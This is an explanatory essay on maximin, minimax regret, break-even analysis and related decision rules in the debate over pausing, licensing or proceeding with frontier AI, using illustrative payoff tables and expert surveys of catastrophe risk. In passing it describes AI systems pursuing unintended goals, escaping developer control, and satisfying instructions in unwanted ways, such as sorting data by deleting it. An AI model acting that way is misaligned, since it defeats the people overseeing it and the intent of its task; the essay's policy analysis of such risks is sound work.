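# Worst-Case and Robust Decision Rules in the Debate over Pausing or Regulating Frontier AI

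## The choice: proceed, license or pause when experts disagree about catastrophe

Worst-case and robust decision rules are methods for choosing between actions when the chooser cannot say how likely the possible outcomes are. They matter for artificial intelligence because governments must decide whether companies may keep building more capable systems, and experts disagree widely about how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. In this debate, a catastrophe is an outcome as bad as human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over AI, or many millions of deaths.

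The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term similarly, for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists medicine, science and poverty reduction among the hoped-for benefits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the danger that worries many researchers: as a model grows more capable, it becomes more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend and better able to escape their control.

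In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. But in September the White House set terms for the industry that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On November 30 Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable but asked for legal speed limits. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

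### What a pause, a licensing rule and a cap would do

A pause is a halt to building more capable AI, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would stop advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and model reviews in place. Proposed lengths vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats five years as a short pause that might cut the risk substantially but might still not be enough.

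A pause in this sense leaves existing systems running, so it does not remove all danger. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause prevents only the second, and only while it lasts. Its effect also depends on what companies do with the computing power it frees. They could use all of it to serve customers, or they could move it into safety research, in which case people would know more by the end of the pause.

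Licensing prohibits developers from training or releasing a frontier system until it has passed required tests or received approval. A pause stops every developer, while licensing stops only those whose systems have not yet met those requirements. Licensing can also follow a pause. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems once the pause ends, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

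It matters whether the check comes before training or only before release. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its developer can copy it easily, and other governments may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone. A test before release may therefore come too late if the system is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by itself.

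A cap limits the computing power, capability or speed of AI development without halting it entirely. Barnett analyses a cap on computing power, in which states prohibit training runs above a set threshold and check that other states do the same. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a cap on capability instead, under which companies could automate their own AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A cap's effect depends on its level. A computing threshold below the size of current training runs comes close to a pause, while one far above them constrains nobody for now. The example below therefore omits caps and covers only the three clearer cases.

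### Options, states of the world and payoffs

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes a problem like this one using a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and a payoff, which is a number for how good or bad each combination would be. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), gives the standard version. Exactly one state is the true one, and a function *w*(*c*, *s*) gives the payoff from choosing option *c* when the true state is *s*. The chooser would like to pick the option with the highest payoff in the true state, but cannot because nobody knows which state that is.

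For frontier AI, the unknown state is roughly how hard it is to make very capable systems safe. Gan treats a closely related question, how much protection a month of safety research provides, as the central unknown for any regulator. A short delay makes AI much safer if the research is productive, but reaching the same limit on danger can take years if it is weak. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out.

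Suppose a government has three options. It can let companies build and release what they like (Proceed), require frontier systems to pass tests first (License), or halt the building of more capable systems (Pause). The world may be in one of three states. In "Easy", AI is safe without new rules. In "Hard", disaster follows unless tests hold dangerous models back. In "Very hard", the tests miss the danger. Today's world has a payoff of 0, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −1000.

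| | Easy | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| License | 80 | 60 | −1000 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Proceed yields the full benefit of AI if AI is safe and ends in catastrophe otherwise. License gives up some of that benefit in Easy, because testing takes time and money. It gives up more in Hard, where some models fail their tests and are not released, but it prevents the catastrophe. In Very hard, a dangerous system passes its tests, so License does no better than Proceed. Pause yields a modest 20 in the first two states, because people keep using the systems they already have and get better at using them. One can read the 0 in Very hard as the result of a longer and stricter halt that wipes out those gains.

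The table also simplifies in ways that favour Pause. It treats the government's decision as binding on everyone, so no rival keeps building, and it leaves out other catastrophes that advanced AI might help prevent.

Before applying any rule, a decision maker can eliminate dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that nobody should choose a dominated option. No option is dominated here, because Proceed is best in Easy, License in Hard and Pause in Very hard.

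However, that result depends on which states are on the list. Removing Very hard, on the ground that good tests will surely catch a dangerous model, rules out Pause before anyone has discussed a probability, because License beats it in both remaining states, 80 to 20 and 60 to 20. Removing Easy instead rules out Proceed, because License beats it in Hard and ties with it in Very hard. Dominitz and Manski warn that a list of states smaller than is realistic makes reasonable options look dominated. They warn equally against a list so long that it disregards credible information. A fair part of the public argument about AI risk is about which states to include, though it can look like an argument about how cautious to be.

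### Expected value, and the number it needs

The usual way to choose among the options that remain is by expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the maxim of preferring the option with the greatest expected value as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. For any option in the table,

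expected value = P(Easy) × payoff in Easy + P(Hard) × payoff in Hard + P(Very hard) × payoff in Very hard.

Take probabilities of 60 percent for Easy, 35 percent for Hard and 5 percent for Very hard. License then has an expected value of 0.60 × 80 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 48 + 21 − 50 = 19. Pause has 12 + 7 + 0 = 19, an exact tie. Proceed has 60 − 350 − 50 = −340. Small shifts in the probabilities break the tie in either direction:

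| Easy / Hard / Very hard | Proceed | License | Pause | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 35% / 5% | −340 | 19 | 19 | License and Pause tie |
| 63% / 35% / 2% | −307 | 51.4 | 19.6 | License |
| 55% / 35% / 10% | −395 | −35 | 18 | Pause |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 78 | 69 | 19.8 | Proceed |

With the chance of Hard held at 35 percent, the choice between License and Pause depends on whether the chance of Very hard is below or above 5 percent. Someone who puts it at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent could agree about every payoff and the method and still recommend different policies. Proceed beats License only if Easy is more than 53 times as likely as Hard, because it gains 20 points over License in the Easy state and loses 1,060 in the Hard state.

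The 5 percent threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs. Counting a catastrophe as −10,000 instead of −1000 would be a reasonable way to value human extinction, and it would lower the break-even chance of Very hard to about half of one percent. The government would still need to estimate that chance, and estimates are harder to defend in this lower range.

Experts disagree widely about such numbers. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI over one full-speed period of development, while Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Part of that gap reflects different assumptions about what people will do, since the 75 percent figure assumes no restraint. But the remaining gap is far wider than the few percentage points that separate License from Pause in the example.

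### When the probabilities are missing

One response is that there may be no correct number to find. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *'We simply do not know'*, builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each. Under Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call "deep uncertainty" or "ambiguity", the chooser can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the figure. Ignorance is worse than either, because the chooser does not even know what kinds of harm to list. The table assumes that the chooser is not in that position.

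Sunstein also describes an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which decision-makers know only that a probability lies within a range, such as between 10 and 20 percent. Bounded uncertainty approaches risk as the range narrows and full Knightian uncertainty as it widens.

A range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein observes that if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The same reasoning works in the AI example if the whole range is on one side of the threshold. If the chance of Hard stays at 35 percent and the chance of Very hard is between 1 and 4 percent, License has the highest expected value throughout the range, so the government doesn't need the exact figure. A range of 2 to 10 percent straddles the threshold. Expected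 value then can't settle the choice until somebody picks a point in the range, which requires the number that the chooser was assumed not to have.

This is why people use decision rules that don't require a firm probability. Dominitz and Manski say that none of these rules is uniquely correct, and that once the dominated options are eliminated, the ways to choose among the rest are at best reasonable. Four such rules matter most in the debate over frontier AI. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state of the world and what the best option for that state would have yielded. Catastrophe-triggered precaution requires protective action once a threat is grave and credible enough, without waiting for a firm probability. Robust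 satisficing means choosing the option that reaches an acceptable result in the widest range of scenarios.

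## Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe can be given a number

The four rules share the premise that nobody has a probability of AI catastrophe reliable enough to base a decision on, though many people give one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company with a public warning. Other leading researchers give odds of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The dispute is about whether a government can use such figures and, if it can't, whether it can decide without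 them.

### What experts and forecasters have estimated

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and it gives only a lower bound. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

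| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are well below Hubinger's, although they cover a less extreme outcome. He estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, while the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, assuming rapid progress.

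The difference between the two rows is more useful to a government than either row alone, because a pause or a cap is meant to slow progress. If speed explained the whole difference, keeping progress slow would cut the risk through 2100 from 10 percent to 2 percent. But the two scenarios the experts described may differ in other ways, and a policy that aimed for the slow scenario might not produce it.

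Another large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher figures. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged that if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would each be more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, they still put five of the 24 risks above 10 percent.

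However, "catastrophic" in that study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

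Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but their results also depended on who answered and what the question was. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed researchers recruited through AI conferences, and it reported 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median chance of extinction or something similarly bad as 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. In another older exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a set of forecasts about AI progress in 2025 and found that three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would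 lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Epoch described such views as fairly common within the AI safety community.

These figures are also hard to apply to the choice between Proceed, License and Pause, because a forecast of "an AI catastrophe" combines a belief about how hard AI is to make safe with a belief about what governments will do. Two people could both accept the earlier probabilities of 60 percent for Easy, 35 percent for Hard and 5 percent for Very hard. If one expects strict licensing, that person's forecast is 5 percent, because only Very hard then ends in disaster. If the other expects no rules, the forecast is 40 percent, because Hard then ends in disaster too. Their answers to a survey would be far apart even though they agree completely about how hard AI is to make safe.

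### Whether such estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not use estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at all. Their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. A forecaster whose estimate supports the restriction must therefore be able to explain that estimate.

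Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, or on a reliable model. For asteroids, scientists do both. They estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from thousands of observed small ones, and they can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Nobody has built or lost control of a superintelligent system, and the outcome depends on technology and politics, which no one can model the way physicists model an asteroid impact. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore rest on personal judgement.

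Personal judgements of the chance differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months in 2022 trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

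Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and a second who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

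Results from the tournament have since supported them on this point. After 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. But the same results weaken their claim that anyone who gives these estimates some weight should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and superforecasters did worse on AI. They had given a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against 8.6 percent from the domain experts, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. Underestimating AI progress doesn't prove that someone underestimates AI risk, but it does remove a reason for trusting the lower numbers more.

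Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and leave the defence of that claim to a later essay. That claim is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and it has no more of a track record than the estimates they reject.

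The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, concedes that the estimates are rough but denies that they are baseless. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson goes on to recommend maximin, but the reply about estimation doesn't depend on that. It is that an AI extinction has no precedent as a whole, while its components do, and a forecaster can estimate each and multiply:

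P(extinction) = P(AI far more capable than humans) × P(it is misaligned, given that) × P(humans die out, given both).

Tokson supports the first component by pointing to the fields in which machines already outperform people. The evidence for the second is systems that satisfied their instructions in unwanted ways, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and the long history of employees and companies that failed to serve those they worked for. The evidence for the third is the record of species that died out when humans or invasive animals arrived. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

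Unlike a bare number, this gives people something specific to argue about, but it doesn't narrow the range much. If, for illustration, the precedents support 50 to 90 percent for the first component and 5 to 50 percent for each of the other two, the product lies anywhere between 0.125 and 22.5 percent. That is a factor of 180, about as wide as the disagreement between the worried and sceptical forecasters. Evidence since 2024, including the Olympiad result, bears mostly on the first component. The other two, which have the widest ranges, depend on how far AI can be compared to a disloyal employee or an invasive species.

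Tokson is right that the numbers have some basis, but it is too weak to establish any one of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Tokson also relies on a claim that most AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or higher, which matches only the highest of the medians AI Impacts found across different wordings of its question.

### Whether every decision implies a probability

Some economists would say this debate is moot because a government uses a probability whether it admits it or not. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this to government. People may say nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the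 train to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack at all likely.

A more formal version is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Congress passes a pause next year, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys both, she spends $1.10 to get $1 back. To avoid such losses, her prices for the two tickets must add up to $1, and prices that meet all such conditions follow the rules of probability.

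A person offered a bet could refuse it, and Phillips-Robins accepts that many people find it far-fetched to require a rational person to take one side of every bet. But Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can't refuse in the same way, because doing nothing about AI is also a policy, and society bears the loss if it is the wrong one.

In the example, with the chance of Hard at 35 percent, a government that prefers License to Pause is acting as if the chance of Very hard were below 5 percent. The choice shows only which side of 5 percent the government's behaviour fits, not what probability it assigns. An observer could not distinguish a government that chose Pause because Pause has the least bad worst outcome from one that chose it after estimating the chance of Very hard at 30 percent. Opinion surveys have the same limitation. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving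 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Those researchers may think the danger is high, or they may think it is modest but have little interest in getting the benefits sooner.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, raises a different objection, that inferring a probability from a choice doesn't supply the objective grounds Knight was concerned with. One can infer probabilities from anybody's behaviour, including the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Sunstein also gives the case of an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person can decide whether to draw, but the decision reveals nothing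 about how many balls are blue. Elster's Norway example makes the same point about numbers that people state only when pressed.

Phillips-Robins replies that if officials must rely on some estimate, the remedy for bad estimates is to improve them. The biases that distort probability judgements also distort the intuitions behind precautionary rules, so officials wouldn't avoid those biases by abandoning the numbers. This is a good reason to keep improving estimates, but it doesn't give the government a reliable number when it has to decide.

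The principle of insufficient reason is a traditional way to assign probabilities under ignorance. It treats every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, and the example shows why. Giving Easy, Hard and Very hard one-third each makes Pause the best option, with an expected value of 13.3 against −286.7 for License. But someone could just as well list twenty ways AI might turn out to be safe and give each the same weight as Hard and Very hard. License then has the higher expected value, 30 against 19.1, even though only the number of possibilities listed has changed.

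Sunstein nevertheless thinks full Knightian uncertainty is rare and officials usually face the bounded kind. That seems true of AI. Few people in the debate would put the chance of catastrophe at zero or 100 percent, and they disagree over a wide range in between.

### What a range can settle

Break-even analysis makes use of a range by turning the question around. Instead of asking how likely a disaster is, it asks how likely the disaster would have to be for a protective measure to be worth its cost. Write *q* for the chance of Very hard and keep Hard at 35 percent, so that the chance of Easy is 0.65 − *q*. The expected values are then

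License: 80 × (0.65 − *q*) + 60 × 0.35 − 1000*q* = 73 − 1080*q*

Pause: 20 × (0.65 − *q*) + 20 × 0.35 = 20 − 20*q*

The two are equal when 53 = 1060*q*, or *q* = 5 percent, the threshold found earlier. Larger benefits would raise the threshold, to about 19 percent if the benefits of AI in Easy were five times as large (500 for Proceed and 400 for License).

Sunstein also shows that the method fails if a new technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion, because there is then no single threshold to compare with the range of probabilities. Even with known payoffs that put the threshold at 5 percent, the published estimates for AI range from well below it to well above it.

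Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for that situation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The chooser starts with a set *P* of probability assignments that seem reasonable. For each option, she works out the expected value under every assignment in the set and keeps the lowest. She then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In symbols, she chooses the option *c* that maximises

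min over *p* in *P* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff, as before. If the set contains a single assignment, this is ordinary expected value. If it contains every possible assignment, including certainty of each state, only the worst payoff matters and the rule becomes maximin. Everything in between is a compromise, with the width of the set determining how cautious the chooser is.

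Applied to the example, again with Hard at 35 percent, the rule gives these results:

| Range for the chance of Very hard | Lowest expected value of License | Lowest expected value of Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 29.8 | 19.2 | License |
| 1% to 10% | −35 | 18 | Pause |
| 1% to 20% | −143 | 16 | Pause |
| 19% to 20% | −143 | 16 | Pause |

Proceed is far behind in every row, at −329 or worse. The last two rows have the same values because each option does worse as Very hard becomes more likely, so its lowest expected value always occurs at the top of the range and the bottom has no effect. Someone who considers 1 percent by far the best estimate, but can't exclude 20 percent, must make the same choice as if the danger were known to be about 20 percent.

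Many people will find that too cautious. A softer version averages each option's lowest and highest expected values, weighted by how cautious the chooser wants to be. In this example, choosing the weight has the same effect as choosing a single probability for Very hard from within the range. If the range is 1 to 20 percent, equal weights give a probability of 10.5 percent, and Pause still wins. License wins only if the pessimistic end gets less than about 21 percent of the weight.

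The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule makes agreement easier in one respect, since people need to settle only whether the top of the range is above or below 5 percent. But they still have to decide whose estimates count. Suppose officials use published figures as a rough guide to the chance of Very hard. If they count only the superforecasters of 2022, three-quarters of whom gave 1 percent or less, the rule selects License. If they also count Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, it selects Pause. To defend including or excluding his figure, they would have to argue about track records, biased samples and the relevance of precedents, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Tokson did, and these are again arguments about probability.

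## Maximin: choosing the option with the least bad worst case

The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule left officials arguing over whose estimates belong in the range. Maximin avoids that argument by using no estimates, because it compares only the options' worst outcomes. In the notation used earlier, the chooser takes the option *c* that maximises

min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*).

"Maximin" is short for maximising the minimum. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics in the 1940s as a way to choose between methods of drawing conclusions from data. Wald's *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) minimises the largest loss instead of maximising the smallest payoff, but the two are equivalent if a loss is a negative payoff. The rule later spread well beyond statistics. Sniedovich (2016), in *Wald's mighty maximin*, describes it as dominant, despite continuing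 criticism, in robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for plans that work even when the planner's data are wrong.

In the example, Proceed and License can each end at −1000, while the worst that Pause can do is 0. Maximin therefore selects Pause. Changing the payoffs often leaves that verdict alone, but changing the list of states does not:

| Version of the example | Worst of Proceed | Worst of License | Worst of Pause | Maximin selects |
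|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | −1000 | −1000 | 0 | Pause |
| Gains from Proceed and License 100 times larger | −1000 | −1000 | 0 | Pause |
| Catastrophe counted as −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | Pause |
| Very hard removed from the list | −1000 | 60 | 20 | License |
| Hard and Very hard both removed | 100 | 80 | 20 | Proceed |

The probability of Very hard doesn't affect maximin's choice as long as that state stays on the list. If a government learned that the probability was one in a million, with Hard still at 35 percent, License would have an expected value of almost 73, compared with 20 for Pause, but maximin would still select Pause. Benefits that arrive only in Easy or Hard don't affect the choice either, however large they are.

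A practical advantage of maximin is that the chooser only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without measuring how far apart they are, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Nobody has to decide whether extinction counts as −1000 or −10,000, a choice that matters a great deal under expected value.

Maximin can give up a great deal to gain very little. The encyclopedia compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. If the first state had a 99 percent chance, that choice would have an expected value of 6.99 instead of 14.9. It would make sense only if the gap between 5 and 6 were very important, such as the difference between surviving and not.

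### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's precautionary principle

The philosopher John Rawls, the rule's best-known defender, thought it suited only special circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* repeats an example of his in which the rule goes wrong. The choice is between a lottery that pays either 0 or 1,000 and one that pays either one-thousandth or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst payoff is one-thousandth higher. That choice is sensible, however, if the chooser will die without that thousandth.

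Rawls needed the rule for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position in it they would occupy. He argued that maximin suits a choice with three features:

- The choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.

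Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb and said that the case for it is strongest when all three features are present to the highest degree. He also stressed that his choosers decide once and can't renegotiate. A decision about AI differs because a government can later lift a pause, although extinction would be permanent.

People can apply the maximin rule to AI policy without accepting Rawls's theory of justice. His theory judges a society partly by how well its worst-off members do, a standard economists also call maximin. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned that this standard and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things" and defended the standard without relying on the rule.

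In a 2006 essay, "A Core Precautionary Principle", the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to public policy. The precautionary principle, in its usual form, holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific proof before acting against a serious threat. Critics complain that it is either too vague to guide anyone or so strict that it forbids almost everything. Gardiner's version requires officials to avoid the worst case when the three conditions hold, and otherwise leaves them free to use other methods.

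In Gardiner's illustration, which Sunstein quotes in the 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty, a person chooses between an option that brings either $100 or getting shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second, and most people would agree if they knew nothing about the odds. The example depends on the odds being unknown, because people might change their minds if the first option almost certainly paid $100 and the second almost certainly led to the slap.

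Gardiner added the condition that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. The philosopher Hopster notes that other writers impose similar limits, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Without some limit, anyone could defeat any proposal by inventing a disaster that might follow from it. But the condition also reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already judging how likely it is. In the example, that judgement determines whether Very hard is on the list, and therefore whether maximin selects Pause or License.

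Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He also claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that claim. It argues that precautionary practices in navigation together fit those intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. If that is right, maximin describes one kind of caution among several, and someone could reject it without being reckless.

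### The maximin case for regulating AI

Tokson applied this reasoning to AI in September 2024, in the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The future of AI is uncertain, so nobody can put firm numbers on its costs and benefits.
2. AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophic harm.
3. When a technology with uncertain costs and benefits poses such a risk, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case.
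4. Regulation has a better worst case than leaving developers alone or waiting for firmer numbers.

It follows that governments should regulate now.

The first premise is the least controversial, and it applies to both sides of the debate. Tokson developed it in a longer article with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin, *Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024). They point out that sceptics who dismiss AI's dangers as speculative should treat its promised benefits the same way, because those are just as uncertain. The second premise relies on expert opinion, which is divided, though a risk can be credible even if only a minority of experts accept it.

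Tokson supports the third premise by describing it as widely held in the literature on regulation, and says maximin can maximise welfare in such situations. Arbel, Tokson and Lin cite Sunstein's work for a similar claim. That support is weaker than it looks. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) says that, in general, the rule is "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. Sunstein allows exceptions, but the argument works only if AI is one of them.

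Arbel, Tokson and Lin give four replies to the objection that maximin would sacrifice AI's benefits. First, many of the more plausible benefits come with harms, as when economic growth brings unemployment and inequality, and regulation need not stop every use of AI. Second, avoiding extinction may justify giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will keep innovating without very capable AI. Third, if an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity, governments could relax the rules until the danger had passed. Fourth, they see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, partly because later generations can still choose to speed up AI development.

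The reply about relaxing the rules is the least convincing, because people can't create a capable AI system on the day an asteroid appears. Arbel, Tokson and Lin acknowledge this problem in a footnote, but answer that a marginal gain in readiness for uncertain threats can't justify having no AI regulation. That is a fair answer to someone who opposes every rule, but it doesn't help much against someone who accepts licensing and objects only to a halt, since a halt would delay capable AI for longer than licensing would.

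The final reply is that a government that pauses too early can change course, while one that waits too long may not get the chance. This asymmetry is real, but it supports keeping options open, a reason for caution that is separate from maximin and doesn't require ignoring probabilities.

Other legal scholars have since made similar arguments. For example, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

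### How well AI meets Rawls's conditions

AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if the catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths, because it would also end everything people's work was meant to contribute to. Even someone who rejects that argument can hardly regard the deaths of everyone alive as acceptable.

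The condition also requires the guaranteed minimum to be tolerable. In the example, the minimum under Pause is 0, or life much as it is today. Most people could accept that, though someone with an illness that better AI might help cure would have good reason to disagree.

AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities, since it seems to be a case of bounded uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that this condition plays only a minor role and that the other two are crucial. On that view, maximin could be reasonable even for a chooser who has a rough idea of the odds.

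*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are precise. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle, and that a moderate version could give the worst case extra weight while still considering other cases.

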